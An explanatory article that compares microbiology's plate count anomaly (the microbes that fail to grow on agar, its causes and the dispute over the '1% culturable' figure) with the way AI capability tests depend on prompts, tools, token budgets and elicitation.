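# The plate count anomaly and hidden AI capabilities: what microbes that fail to grow can teach about testing models

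## What are plate counts and AI capability tests?

The plate count anomaly is a large mismatch between two counts of the microbes in a natural sample. Microbiologists can spread some of the sample on a nutrient jelly and count the colonies that grow, or they can count the cells under a microscope. In seawater, the colonies often account for fewer than one cell in a hundred. Many of the missing organisms grew later, when microbiologists changed the jelly or the growing conditions.

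Like plate counts, the scores of artificial intelligence models on capability tests depend on the test conditions. Changing the instructions given to a model, the software it runs with or the amount of computing it uses can change its score.

### Colonies and cells

A plate is a shallow dish of agar, a jelly made from seaweed extract. The nutrients in the agar make up the medium. A single bacterium on the plate is too small to see, but if the medium suits it, it divides repeatedly until its descendants form a visible spot called a colony. Each colony therefore marks a place where at least one living cell landed and grew. A plate count uses the number of colonies to estimate the number of living microbes in the sample.

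Most samples hold so many microbes that their colonies would merge, so the analyst dilutes the sample first. *BAM Chapter 3* (Maturin and Peeler, 2001), part of the US Food and Drug Administration's manual for food laboratories, gives the standard steps. The analyst transfers 10 ml of the sample into 90 ml of sterile liquid, shakes the bottle 25 times, and repeats the transfer from bottle to bottle, so that each is a tenth as concentrated as the one before. The analyst then puts one millilitre from each bottle into each of two dishes and pours melted agar over it. The dishes sit upside down at 35°C for 48 hours before the analyst counts the colonies. In the other common version, the spread plate, the analyst spreads a small volume over agar that has already set. LibreTexts' *Introduction to Enumeration of Bacteria* gives this volume as 0.1 to 1.0 ml.

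A short formula leads back from the plate to the sample. If $C$ colonies grow from a plated volume $V$ at dilution $D$ (0.01 for a 100-fold dilution), the sample held

$$N = \frac{C}{V \times D}$$

colony-forming units per millilitre. The unit has this awkward name because some bacteria stay stuck together after they divide, as the laboratory manual chapter *Standard Plate Count* explains, and a clump of ten cells makes one colony just as a single cell does.

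Maturin and Peeler trust only plates with 25 to 250 colonies. Below 25, multiplying the count by the dilution factor magnifies small sampling errors. Above 250, colonies become hard to tell apart and can inhibit one another's growth, which lowers the count.

A direct count measures the number of cells in a sample without growing them. *Standard inocula preparations reduce the bacterial diversity and reliability of regulatory biodegradation tests* describes one version. The researchers mixed the sample with DAPI, a dye that binds to DNA and glows under ultraviolet light, and left it in the dark for 30 minutes. They then drew the liquid through a filter with pores of 0.2 micrometres, small enough to hold back nearly all bacteria. Under the microscope, they counted the glowing cells in 20 randomly chosen fields of view, which together cover a small part of the filter. Scaling the average per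 field up to the whole filter and dividing by the volume of sample on it gives the number of cells per millilitre. If 1 ml of water containing a million cells passes through a filter of 1,195 square millimetres, and each field of view covers a hundredth of a square millimetre, the average field will show about eight cells, and twenty fields about 170.

Laboratories can also use a flow cytometer, an instrument that passes cells one by one through a beam of light. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *The quest for environmental analytical microbiology* that it can produce a count within 15 minutes and that repeat counts vary by less than 3%. Direct counts are still imperfect because debris and clumps cause the cytometer to miscount, microscope counts depend on the operator's skill, and an ordinary DNA stain marks dead cells as well as living ones.

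For example, a water sample might hold 1,000,000 cells per millilitre by direct count. The analyst dilutes it 100-fold, to 10,000 cells per millilitre, and spreads 0.1 ml on a plate, so 1,000 cells reach the agar. After incubation the plate shows 5 colonies, which is 0.5% of the cells plated. The formula gives the same percentage, since 5 ÷ (0.1 × 0.01) is 5,000 colony-forming units per millilitre, compared with 1,000,000 cells per millilitre by direct count.

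A careful laboratory would not rely on those 5 colonies, since a second plate from the same bottle might easily show 3 or 8. It would instead dilute the sample only 10-fold, so that the same 0.1 ml contains 10,000 cells and should produce about 50 colonies, well within the trusted range.

Real seawater comes very close to these round numbers. Heins and Harder (2022), in *Particle-associated bacteria in seawater dominate the colony-forming microbiome on ZoBell marine agar*, sampled the North Sea off the island of Helgoland on 25 April 2018 and found 1.1 million stained cells per millilitre. On ZoBell marine agar, the standard plate medium for marine bacteria for more than 60 years, the same water gave 5,433 colony-forming units per millilitre, or 0.5%. The uncertainty on the colony figure was wide, at plus or minus 2,340, yet even the top of that range comes to only 0.7% of the cells. (Other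 stretches of ocean differ: *Top abundant deep ocean heterotrophic bacteria can be retrieved by cultivation* reports shares from 0.01% to 3.5%.)

That 0.5% depends on both the water and the procedure. Heins and Harder counted only colonies more than a millimetre across, so a microbe that grew into a smaller speck was recorded as not having grown. The full set of test conditions is called the protocol, and for a plate count it consists mainly of the medium, the temperature and the waiting time. A bacterium that needs two weeks to form a colony will not show up on a plate checked after 48 hours, however healthy it was in the sample. The word "culturable", which describes a microbe that can grow in the laboratory, therefore means little without the conditions. "Uncultured" means only that nobody has grown the organism yet.

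### The parts of an AI test

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Its developers train it on a very large amount of text by adjusting billions of internal numbers. Nobody can tell from those numbers what the finished model can do, so evaluators have to give it tasks and grade the results. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks with a scoring method.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes one such test in unusual detail. Most of the team works at the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests advanced models. In their main experiment, they ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks.

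| Benchmark | Tasks used | Tools | Scoring | Token cap per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 86 jobs at a computer's command line | command line, Python | automatic tests, pass or fail | 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 software engineering problems | command line, Python | automatic tests, pass or fail | 30 million |
| FrontierMath | 12 expert-level mathematics problems | command line, Python | code checked against a reference solution | 10 million |
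| HealthBench (Hard) | 100 medical conversations | none | second model grades against physicians' criteria, with partial credit | 10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 expert-knowledge questions | none | second model marks right or wrong | 5 million |

Testers give the model each task in a prompt, the text that states the problem and any instructions about how to answer. The prompt may be only a question, or it may include advice to plan first and check the work.

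The scoring rule decides what counts as success. Evaluators can score a programming problem mechanically by running the model's code against a set of tests. Free-form answers are harder to grade, and evaluators often use another language model to grade them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public bodies in nine countries and the European Union, advises in its guide *Best Practice* (2026) that evaluators compare the grading model's scores with human ones on a sample of answers.

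Tools let a model do things other than write. With a command line, it can run a program, read the error message and try again. Software called a scaffold passes the model's commands to the tools and returns the results, keeping the work going step by step. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple scaffold for every model in the main experiment. A model can take in only so much text at once, so when the record of the work passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary the model had written.

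A token is a piece of text, typically a word or part of one. The token budget is the amount of text a model may read and write during one attempt, and it serves as a measure of the computing used. The attempt ends when the budget runs out, even if the model hasn't finished. Budgets vary widely. On Humanity's Last Exam, evaluators have typically allowed 64,000 tokens, while McFadyen and colleagues allowed 5 million.

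Test results also depend on the number of attempts and how the evaluator combines them. The same model will often give different answers to the same prompt, so McFadyen and colleagues ran every task five times under each set of conditions. If a model has a one-in-five chance of solving a problem on each independent try, its average score is 20%, but its chance of at least one success in five tries is $1 - 0.8^5$, or about 67%. The average measures how reliable the model is, while the chance of at least one success indicates whether it can solve the problem at all if someone is willing to keep trying.

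Models could also submit up to 999 answers in a single run. In one condition, the software confirmed only that the answer had been saved. In the other, called oracle feedback, the software reported whether the answer was correct, and the model could keep working if it was not. Someone trying to break into a computer system gets similar feedback because they can see whether they got in, but someone asking for a medical opinion usually doesn't.

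Together these choices make up the protocol of an AI evaluation, the counterpart of the medium, the temperature and the 48 hours.

### Elicitation and fine-tuning

Evaluators rarely find a good protocol on the first try. Elicitation is the work of finding prompts, tools, budgets or training that make a model show what it can do. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists some of the usual techniques, such as prompting the model to break a problem into parts, generating many answers and picking the best, and having several copies of the model criticise one another's work. The institute compares the gains from such techniques to those from training with five to twenty times more computing power.

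The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score under a given protocol and its score under better conditions. If a model solves 30% of a set of problems from a bare prompt, and 50% with tools and a longer budget, the gap is 20 percentage points. The figure depends on which better protocol somebody tried, and an even better one may exist.

Elicitation can also overstate a model's ability. If an evaluator tries fifty prompts on the same questions and reports the best result, the score is partly luck. The International Network therefore recommends splitting the questions. With a benchmark of 100, an evaluator might explore on two to five, tune the prompts and settings on 70 or so, and hold back the remaining quarter for the final run. Elicitation also doesn't always aim for the highest possible score. A company choosing a model for customer service wants to know how it will behave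 in ordinary use, and a score achieved with an elaborate scaffold is a poor guide to that.

Unlike prompts, tools and budgets, fine-tuning changes the model itself. The developer or evaluator continues training a finished model on selected examples, which adjusts its internal numbers. A model that can solve a type of problem but answers in the wrong form might need only a modest set of worked examples. However, according to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), training a model on tasks with very constrained answers, such as yes or no, can impair its ability to write coherent free-form text. If a model succeeds only after fine-tuning, evaluators also have to ask whether the training uncovered an ability or added one.

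### Why a missed ability would matter

A single fixed protocol for growing microbes on plates can miss most of the microbes in a sample, and a single fixed test protocol might similarly miss much of what an AI model can do. Microbiologists knew that their plates were missing microbes because they could compare the plate count with a microscope count. An AI evaluator who sees a model fail usually has no second measurement to compare with the result.

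Governments are beginning to rely on these tests. In August 2026, weeks after AI agents had breached several companies, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026). In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark intended to help government agencies judge the risk that models pose in chemistry (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

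Suppose a model fails every task in a hacking test, and its developer releases it with light safeguards because of that result. The decision may be sound if the model lacks the skill. But if it failed because its token budget ran out halfway through each task, anyone willing to pay for a larger budget may obtain an ability the safeguards weren't designed for. McFadyen and colleagues give this warning about low scores, and compare the usual practice to judging a human expert under severe time pressure. A test that overstates a model's abilities can also do harm, by keeping people from using a useful and fairly harmless system.

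Evaluators have not yet agreed on how to run these tests. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released draft guidance on automated benchmarks for public comment. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* states that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

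## How many microbes fail to grow, and how is that known?

Microbiologists have known about the shortfall for more than a century. Histories of the subject often begin with Heinrich Winterberg's 1898 paper on how to count bacteria, *Zur Methodik der Bakterienzählung*, published in the *Zeitschrift für Hygiene und Infectionskrankheiten*. Robert Koch was one of the journal's editors, and later writers called plate counting "the Koch method" after him. In 1911 J. Amann published a paper on counting the bacteria in water directly under a microscope.

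Winslow (1905), in *The Number of Bacteria in Sewage and Sewage Effluents Determined by Plating*, compared microscope and plate counts of bacteria in sewage. For the microscope count, he dried a twentieth of a millilitre of sewage on a thin glass slip, stained it and counted the bacteria in representative fields of view. The average for 25 samples from a main Boston sewer was 29 million cells per millilitre. Plates of nutrient gelatin, kept at 20°C for 48 hours, gave 1.69 million per millilitre, about 6% of the microscope count.

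Winslow also changed the growing conditions. Agar plates at 37°C gave a count of 1.4 million after a day, and a medium made with a commercial nutrient gave 2.93 million after a week. The best conditions gave about twice the count of the worst but still recovered only a tenth of the cells. In sand-filtered water, the microscope count was 70 times the gelatin count.

Winslow saw that the microscope count could exceed the plate count because a colony had grown from a clump of cells, the stain had coloured dead bacteria, or living bacteria had failed to grow. To check for dead cells, Winslow and a colleague, Willcomb, followed pure cultures of ordinary bacteria as they died. The microscope count fell along with the plate count, and in one case 100 million cells per millilitre disappeared within four hours, leaving nothing that would take the stain. Winslow concluded that most of the excess came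 from organisms that did not grow on the plates. This was reasonable evidence for sewage, but it came from bacteria that grow easily, and the dead cells of other species may last longer.

In *High proportions of bacteria and archaea across most biomes remain uncultured*, Steen, Crits-Christoph and colleagues (2019) credit the finding to a 1932 paper in Russian by A. S. Razumov, who compared microscope counts of bacteria in water with plate counts and found far fewer bacteria on the plates. James Staley and Allan Konopka named the mismatch "the great plate count anomaly" in 1985, according to *Running after ghosts* (2021), a review of research on gut bacteria.

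### The size of the shortfall

Lloyd, Steen and colleagues (2018) give the broadest measurement in *Phylogenetically Novel Uncultured Microbial Cells Dominate Earth Microbiomes*, which collects 347 experiments from 26 studies of lakes, rivers, drinking water, seawater, soil, animals, and rock and sediment deep below the surface. In the median experiment, 0.5% of the cells grew, the same share as in the North Sea sample off Helgoland.

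Results varied widely around the median. Steen and colleagues give the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the experiments, as 0.025% to 4.3%, a 172-fold difference. In a quarter of the experiments, fewer than one cell in 4,000 grew, while in another quarter more than one in 24 did.

Most people would assume that these were results from ordinary plates, but Lloyd and colleagues looked for studies that used a different technique, the most-probable-number method. A laboratory dilutes a sample until some tubes of liquid medium receive no cell that can grow, then works backwards from the share of tubes that stay clear. If that share is $p_0$, and the cells have scattered at random among the tubes, the average number of growing cells per tube is

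$$m = -\ln p_0$$

If 37% of the tubes stay clear, $m$ is about 1. If the direct count shows that each tube received 200 cells on average, then one in 200, or 0.5%, grew.

Where a study had tried several kinds of incubation, Lloyd and colleagues used the highest yield. Many of the original researchers had also used weak media and waited for months. The 0.5% figure therefore already reflects considerable effort to get cells to grow, and a standard plate checked after two days could easily yield less.

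Other attempts have done much better. Lloyd and colleagues found that newer techniques grew 25% of cells on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points, across 38 measurements from places such as fish guts, rice paddies and farm soils. A soil experiment, *Influence of Substrate Concentration on the Culturability of Heterotrophic Soil Microbes* (2020), reached about 20% after 11 weeks. The researchers diluted the soil cells into many small wells and defined culturability as the number of cells that grew divided by the number put in. Not all growth in a well led to a usable laboratory culture. Of the 214 wells with growth, 182 produced cultures that survived transfer to a larger flask, and 133 of those contained a single kind of microbe.

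A few samples hardly show the anomaly. Steen and colleagues cite yields of 70% or more from the human gut, the surface of marine sediment, and lakes that had recently received volcanic ash.

### Counting microbes by their genes

A yield of 0.5% doesn't show which organisms failed to grow. They might be unknown to science or closely related to species that laboratories grow every day. To find out, microbiologists read the sequence of the 16S rRNA gene, which encodes part of the ribosome, the structure that builds a cell's proteins. All bacteria carry this gene, and so do archaea, single-celled organisms that look like bacteria but form a separate branch of life. Roughly, the more the gene's sequence differs between two organisms, the more distantly they are related.

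Lloyd and colleagues compared 16S sequences from thousands of studies with those of every officially named species in culture. If a sequence matched a cultured organism at more than 96.6% of its positions, they placed it in the same genus, the rank just above species. If its best match was below 86%, they placed it in a phylum that nobody had cultured. (A phylum is broad enough that humans, frogs and sea squirts all belong to the same one.) For each environment, they then multiplied each group's share of the sequences by published estimates of how many cells live there.

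| Environment | Cells, in units of $10^{26}$ | From cultured genera | From uncultured genera, families, orders or classes | From uncultured phyla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marine sediment | 2,900 | 13% | 66% | 20% |
| Soil | 2,560 | 18% | 50% | 33% |
| Underground, on land | 2,500 | 28% | 48% | 23% |
| Seawater | 1,010 | 14% | 63% | 23% |
| Freshwater | 1.3 | 11% | 64% | 25% |
| All environments | 8,974 | 19% | 56% | 25% |

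By this estimate 81% of the microbial cells on Earth belong to genera, or to larger groups, that no laboratory has cultured.

The estimate rests on several simplifications. Lloyd and colleagues assumed that each cell carries one copy of the gene, although the fully sequenced genomes they checked averaged 3.8 copies in bacteria and 1.8 in archaea. They argue that correcting for this would raise the uncultured share, because it would give more weight to archaea, which are less well cultured. They also counted only organisms with an official name as cultured, which overstates the uncultured share. *Pelagibacter*, among the most abundant bacteria in the sea, grows in the laboratory, but they counted it as uncultured because it had not met the formal requirements for a name. They found few other cases of this kind.

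The 25% figure for uncultured phyla is less secure than the 81%. *Sizing Up the Uncultured Microbial Majority* (2018), a commentary on the study, points out that other researchers draw the boundary of a phylum at a match of 75% to 83%. Under that definition, many of the same organisms would count as remote members of a known phylum, so the 25% might shrink a great deal even though the organisms would be just as unfamiliar.

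The main exception is the human body and places close to people, where 45% to 97% of the sequences came from cultured species and genera. Lloyd and colleagues attribute this partly to effort, since microbiologists have had strong medical reasons to grow the microbes that live on us. *Extensive culturomics of 8 healthy samples enhances metagenomics efficiency* (2019) reports that researchers had considered 80% of gut bacteria uncultivable. Its team grew samples under many different conditions and obtained cultures that matched 67% of the DNA readings from the same samples.

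In the gene survey, 19% of cells belonged to cultured genera, but only 0.5% of cells grow in a typical experiment, which suggests that most cells from cultured genera don't grow either. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different samples, but they differ nearly fortyfold. Unknown organisms can account for much of the anomaly, but a substantial part must come from cells whose relatives have grown in a laboratory.

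### The dispute over "1%"

Textbooks and papers have often summarized this as "only 1% of microbes are culturable." Martiny (2019), in *High proportions of bacteria are culturable across major biomes*, showed that people use this sentence to make three different claims. It can mean that 1% of the cells in a sample would grow if someone tried every available method, that 1% of the taxa (kinds of microbe) would grow, or that 1% of the cells form colonies on a standard agar plate.

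These numbers can differ widely for a single sample. Suppose 1,000 cells belong to 20 species, with 620 cells in one common species and 20 in each of the others. If microbiologists know how to grow only the common species, they can grow 62% of the cells but 5% of the species. And if most of the cells are dormant, a standard plate might show only five colonies, or 0.5% of the cells.

Martiny found the origin of the claim "rather murky". One review that later papers often cite for it gives no data or reference. Another, by Rudolf Amann and co-workers in 1995, has a table comparing plate counts with direct counts, so the original claim was probably about standard plates. Later writers mostly used the sentence to make the much stronger claims about what any method can grow.

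Martiny tested those claims by comparing 100 gene sequences from each of 40 microbial communities, from human bodies, air, seawater, lakes, soil and marine sediment, with their closest matches among cultured organisms. On average, 52% of the sequences and 35% of the taxa matched a cultured organism with at least 97% similarity. The median similarity was above 99% in human samples and about 93% in marine sediment. Martiny concluded that the 1% claim had become false for cells and doubtful for taxa, and that "many if not most abundant lineages" were already in culture. Martiny did not challenge the version of the claim about standard plates, since few microbiologists would dispute that these plates miss most cells.

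The conclusion surprised Andrew Steen, who had just helped estimate that 81% of cells belong to uncultured genera or higher groups. In the blog post *Quantifying the uncultureds*, Steen describes how a tweet about Martiny's paper set off an argument among microbiologists, several of whom had never met. They wrote a reply together in about two weeks.

Their main objection is that Martiny's sequences came from studies that copied the 16S gene with primers, short pieces of DNA that attach to a matching stretch of the gene and start the copying. Researchers designed the common primers around known organisms, so the primers can miss a microbe whose gene is too different. The alternative is a metagenome, made by sequencing all the DNA in a sample. Steen and colleagues compared the two kinds of data across 14 environments. Bacteria with a close cultured relative were 1.8 times as common in the primer-based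 data as in the metagenomes, while bacteria from uncultured phyla were about half as common. The two sets of data came from different samples, so the exact factors are uncertain.

They also criticised the matching software for ignoring gaps. When one gene had a stretch of letters that another lacked, the software compared only the letters that lined up. Two genes 1,500 letters long that differ by a missing stretch of 30 letters would count as identical, although they are 98% alike if every missing letter counts as a difference. With a threshold of 97%, changes this small can move many organisms across it.

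Steen and colleagues then ran a stricter comparison on about 48,000 sequences that another team had collected without primers. Only 6% matched a cultured organism at more than 97%. Each sequence stood for a group of similar ones, so the 6% is a share of taxa and should be compared with Martiny's 35%, not the 52%. Part of the drop may also come from the size of the survey. Martiny had found that the cultured share of taxa falls as a survey grows, because larger surveys pick up more rare organisms.

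Correcting for primer bias brings the two estimates close together. Martiny's 52% divided by 1.8 is 29%, and Lloyd and colleagues found that 28% of bacterial sequences in metagenomes came from cultured genera. (Their 19% for the whole planet is lower because it gives more weight to places with very many cells, such as soil and sediment.) The match may be partly luck, since the surveys covered different places, but it suggests that primer bias explains much of the gap between the original estimates.

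Steen and colleagues agreed with Martiny that microbiologists should retire the 1% axiom, but they objected to Martiny's replacement for it. They argued that a 97% match cannot show that an organism is culturable, because strains of the same species can differ in the conditions they need.

Martiny replied in 2020, in *The '1% culturability paradigm' needs to be carefully defined*, that even if the criticisms are right, the 1% claim is still wrong today. This is hard to deny, since 6% of taxa and 19% of cells are both well above 1%. Isobe (磯部, 2020) summarises the exchange for Japanese readers in *環境中の微生物はどれくらい培養できるか* ("How many of the microbes in the environment can be cultured?"). Isobe observes that the results differ less than the papers' titles suggest, and that both sides wanted more effort to go into growing microbes. Steen and colleagues feared that funders would lose interest if they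 believed most microbes were already in culture, while Martiny thought the 1% claim had discouraged researchers from trying to grow them.

The share in culture also matters for interpreting genes. *The Great Plate 'Debate'* (2019), a blog post from the lab of Steen's co-author Noah Fierer, explains that biologists have learned what microbial genes do largely by studying a few well-known cultures. When a sample contains only distant relatives of those cultures, its genes are much harder to interpret.

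A later paper, *Sequencing-guided re-estimation and promotion of cultivability for environmental bacteria*, reports growing microbes from six soils and five samples of activated sludge, the microbe-rich material that treatment plants use to clean sewage. The researchers counted cells and colonies in the usual way, then sequenced the DNA from both the original samples and the plates. The share of taxa that grew was about 2.8 to 6 times the share of cells that did. A taxon needs only a few growing cells to appear on the plate, so it can count as cultivable while nearly all of its members fail to form a colony.

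The 1% figure is roughly the right order of magnitude for the share of microbes that grow on standard plates in many natural samples, but the middle range runs from 0.025% to 4.3%, so the share varies too much to use 1% as a constant. The figure is wrong as an estimate of what microbiologists can grow with every method they have.

### What a cell without a colony may be

A cell that appears under the microscope but leaves no colony may be in any of four states. In the first, it is alive and active but cannot grow on the medium. Winslow already knew, for example, that the bacteria that help purify sewage by turning ammonia into nitrate do not grow on gelatin plates. In the second, the medium kills the cell, because some substances in an ordinary plate are poisonous to some microbes.

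The cell may also have been dead before it reached the plate. Dead cells can't grow on any medium, but they still take up the stain, so they raise the direct count and make the anomaly look larger than it is. This is a particular problem in the gut, where bacteria constantly arrive with food. *Extensive culturomics of 8 healthy samples enhances metagenomics efficiency* suggests that dead bacteria may explain some of the DNA that matched no culture in the study.

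Finally, the cell may be dormant, meaning alive but inactive. In some natural waters, up to 90% of cells show no measurable metabolism when researchers test them with dyes or offer them labelled food. Some of those cells may be dead or slow, and researchers cannot always distinguish them from dormant cells by testing activity. Because of dormancy, two genetically identical cells can also behave differently on the same plate, with one dividing at once while the other stays inactive.

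A blank patch of agar looks the same in all four cases. If more colonies appear on a second medium, at least some of the missing cells were alive and the first medium did not support their growth. If none appear, the cells may be dead, dormant or in need of a third medium.

### Temporary non-growers and unknown lineages

Some dormant cells belong to species that laboratories grow routinely. A 1982 paper by Huai-Shu Xu and colleagues described *Escherichia coli*, the standard laboratory bacterium, and *Vibrio cholerae*, which causes cholera, surviving in estuary water and seawater but failing to grow in culture. Microbiologists call such cells viable but non-culturable. The term refers to a temporary condition of a living cell from a group that somebody has cultured, and the same cell may grow again later.

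Lloyd and colleagues distinguish these cells from what they call phylogenetically divergent non-cultured cells, which belong to an order or larger group with no cultured members. They propose that such lineages fail to grow in culture for more basic reasons. These lineages may depend on chemical exchanges with other species, need extremely scarce nutrients, require conditions that are hard to maintain in a laboratory, or grow very slowly.

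The distinction may explain why the newer methods succeeded. They grew about 25% of cells, but the organisms they added to the collections were at most members of new families, with none from a new order or phylum. Lloyd and colleagues noticed that the yields roughly matched the share of cells in each environment that belonged to families already in culture. They inferred that the methods had mostly revived viable but non-culturable cells and had not grown the deeply divergent lineages.

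The match between the percentages is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it. A cell from a known family may grow on a new medium because the medium suits it better, even if the cell was never dormant. The distinction also sorts organisms by their relatives, which does not explain why a particular cell fails to grow. A year later, Steen and colleagues, a group that included Lloyd, warned that a 16S sequence cannot show whether an organism is culturable. The two categories are best taken to mean that a cell with close relatives in culture is more likely to grow after a modest change of conditions than a cell with none.

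Evidence from RNA, the working copies that a cell makes from its genes, suggests that the strange sequences do not come mainly from dead cells or stray DNA. Ribosomes consist largely of RNA, and a cell that contains ribosomes is at least ready to be active. Lloyd and colleagues therefore examined RNA from 381 samples. Uncultured phyla accounted for 65% of the bacterial sequences and 71% of the archaeal ones, while cultured genera accounted for only 4% and 5%. The strange sequences made up a larger share of the RNA than of the DNA, but their share should have been smaller in the RNA if they had come mainly from dead cells.

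The size of the rise is unreliable. The laboratory that produced these data removes much of the ribosomal RNA before sequencing, using probes almost certainly based on cultured organisms. Such probes would remove RNA from familiar microbes more thoroughly than RNA from unfamiliar ones, which would inflate the unfamiliar microbes' share. Lloyd and colleagues acknowledge this bias and cite a comparison of DNA and RNA from the same Gulf of Mexico water samples, which also found uncultured groups to be active. Together these results are good evidence that many of the divergent lineages are alive in their natural habitats, but they do not show what fraction of the cells seen under a microscope is alive.

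A lineage that has repeatedly failed to grow in the lab may still be able to grow there. Steen and colleagues recommend that microbiologists say "uncultured" instead of "unculturable", because failed attempts cover only the conditions tried, and a single success would prove that the organism can grow. The bacterial phylum FBP had no cultured member until 2018, when Guillaume Tahon and colleagues described *Abditibacterium utsteinense*, which they had isolated from Antarctic soil after months of waiting, using a very weak medium.

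## What in the standard medium stops microbes from growing?

Some microbes fail to grow because of the way laboratories prepare the plate. To kill stray microbes, laboratories heat the medium in an autoclave, a pressure vessel filled with steam at about 121°C. Many media contain phosphate, which keeps the acidity steady, and microbiologists have commonly heated it together with the agar. Tanaka, Kawasaki and colleagues found that heating the two together lowers the colony count (*A hidden pitfall in the preparation of agar media undermines microorganism cultivability*, 2014).

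### Hydrogen peroxide

Tanaka and colleagues made the same medium in two ways. They autoclaved the agar and phosphate together for one version and separately for the other, mixing them just before the agar set. They then plated a pure culture of the bacterium *Gemmatimonas aurantiaca* and samples of soil, sediment and water. All four produced more colonies on the separately heated medium, and the colonies from the natural samples matched the original communities more closely. Chemical tests suggested that the cause was hydrogen peroxide, which damages cells and forms when agar and phosphate are heated together.

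Kato, Yamagishi and colleagues (2018), in *Isolation of Previously Uncultured Slow-Growing Bacteria by Using a Simple Modification*, combined separate heating with a longer wait. Forest soil and pond sediment again produced more colonies on the separately heated medium. The team isolated bacteria from colonies that appeared only after the first week, 98 from the separately heated medium and 74 from the other. The 98 included more bacteria without close cultured relatives than the 74 did, and one was different enough to belong to a new order. The team retested some of the slow growers, and these formed visible colonies only on the separately heated medium.

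Microbes that live without oxygen are generally more sensitive to this kind of damage. In *Improved Isolation of Uncultured Anaerobic Bacteria using Medium Prepared with Separate Sterilization*, Kato, Terashima and colleagues (2020) spread sludge from a Japanese sewage plant on both media and kept some plates in oxygen-free bags. On those plates, separate heating raised the colony count two- to threefold. Clostridia, a class of bacteria that mostly cannot tolerate oxygen, grew only on the separately heated medium.

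Although the separately heated medium produced more colonies, the overall diversity of the isolates hardly differed between the media in two of the three growing conditions. Novel types were more common on the separately heated medium in all three, but the numbers were small. With oxygen, the team found 13 novel types among 67 isolates from that medium, compared with 5 among 68 from the other.

These comparisons could not prove that peroxide was responsible, because heating agar with phosphate may produce other harmful substances too. Watanabe, Igarashi and colleagues (2022), in *Critical Effect of H2O2 in the Agar Plate on the Growth*, therefore made every plate the same way, without added phosphate, and stirred in measured amounts of peroxide after heating. They spread fresh water from beside a pond at Hokkaido University on plates with four peroxide concentrations and counted the colonies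 after ten days at 20°C. They also tested five common laboratory species and two strains they had isolated from the water. The table gives concentrations in micromoles per litre (µM); 15 µM is about half a milligram of peroxide per litre.

| Peroxide in the plate | Result |
|---|---|
| 1.8 µM | Most freshwater colonies (the baseline) |
| 3.2 µM | 20% fewer freshwater colonies |
| 7.2 µM | Neither of the two isolated freshwater strains grows |
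| 8.3 µM | Over 60% fewer freshwater colonies |
| About 15 µM or more | Typical level when agar and phosphate are heated together |
| 17.3 µM | Over 80% fewer freshwater colonies |
| 48.8 µM | All five laboratory species still grow |

An ordinary plate can therefore suppress most of the colonies from a pond sample while *Escherichia coli* grows well on it. Watanabe and colleagues suggest that this tolerance may have helped such species become laboratory standards. It would also have hidden the problem from any laboratory that checked its plates with *E. coli*.

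The experiment used a single water sample. The lowest peroxide concentration tested was far above the nanomolar levels in natural fresh water, so some microbes may have failed to grow even on the best plates. Still, peroxide at these levels explains only part of the anomaly. A loss of 80% means the best plates gave five times as many colonies as the worst, and a fivefold gain would raise a yield of 0.5% to only 2.5%.

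A microbe's sensitivity to peroxide is hard to predict from its genes. Both freshwater strains carry what looks like a gene for catalase, an enzyme that breaks down peroxide, yet neither showed any catalase activity. Sensitivity also depends on a cell's recent history. Kameya, Kanazaki and Okamoto (2019) found that peroxide and related compounds had little effect on normal *E. coli*, but that cells that had survived heat treatment were sensitive. An additive raised the survivors' colony count tenfold.

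The review *Individuality, phenotypic differentiation, dormancy and ‘persistence’ in culturable bacterial systems* points out that moving a cell to a better medium will not help if the first plate has already killed it.

### Other inhibitors in the gel

Heating the phosphate separately does not make the gel harmless to every microbe. Peng, Tamura and colleagues (2026) took this step in *Overcoming gelling agent–derived inhibitory factors enables the cultivation of fastidious nitrifiers*, a study of microbes that live by turning ammonia into nitrite or nitrite into nitrate. Eight strains grew well in liquid, but seven of them formed no colonies on solid media, whether the gel was agar, the purer agarose or a substitute called gellan gum.

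To test whether the gel was inhibiting growth, researchers soaked autoclaved gel in water, filtered the water and added it to a liquid culture of a *Nitrospira* strain called ND1. The culture stopped converting nitrite. Peroxide was below the detection limit of 1 µM, and adding catalase did not restore growth, so the inhibitor had to be some other substance. Thoroughly washed gel had little or no effect. But when the researchers autoclaved the washed gel again, water from it inhibited the bacteria, which indicates that the heating produces the inhibitors.

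Peng and colleagues have not identified these substances. Earlier work found two furan acids in agar that inhibit some slow-growing bacteria, according to *Philodulcilactobacillus myokoensis gen. nov., sp. nov*, but these acids may not affect the nitrifiers.

Washing the gel before use let ND1 form colonies, but only on gellan gum. The other nitrite-oxidising strains and an ammonia-oxidising archaeon also grew on washed gellan gum, while two ammonia-oxidising bacteria still failed to grow on any washed gel. The team then tried the method on samples of sludge, soil and fresh water that had been fed ammonia or nitrite for months to enrich them in nitrifiers. This produced 19 nitrifier colonies, including five related to *Nitrospira*. According to Peng and colleagues, every nitrite-oxidising species before this had first been isolated in liquid.

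The choice of gel also affects ordinary soil counts. *Comparative Analysis of the Cultured and Total Bacterial Community*, a study of soil around wheat roots, reports that replacing agar with gellan gum raised colony counts by 30% to 180% on one common medium. On another medium, whose phosphate the researchers had already heated separately, the switch raised counts by 10% to 127%.

### Too much food and too little time

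A plate is also far richer than most natural waters. Plate media contain nutrients at millimolar concentrations, roughly a thousand times the micromolar concentrations in the open sea. Microbes that can live on very little are called oligotrophs, though microbiologists haven't agreed on a threshold. Many marine oligotrophs have small genomes and run their nutrient pumps all the time, which works well where food is always scarce. Some also lack the system that other bacteria use to shut off the inflow of ammonium, so they may be poorly equipped for a sudden abundance of nutrients.

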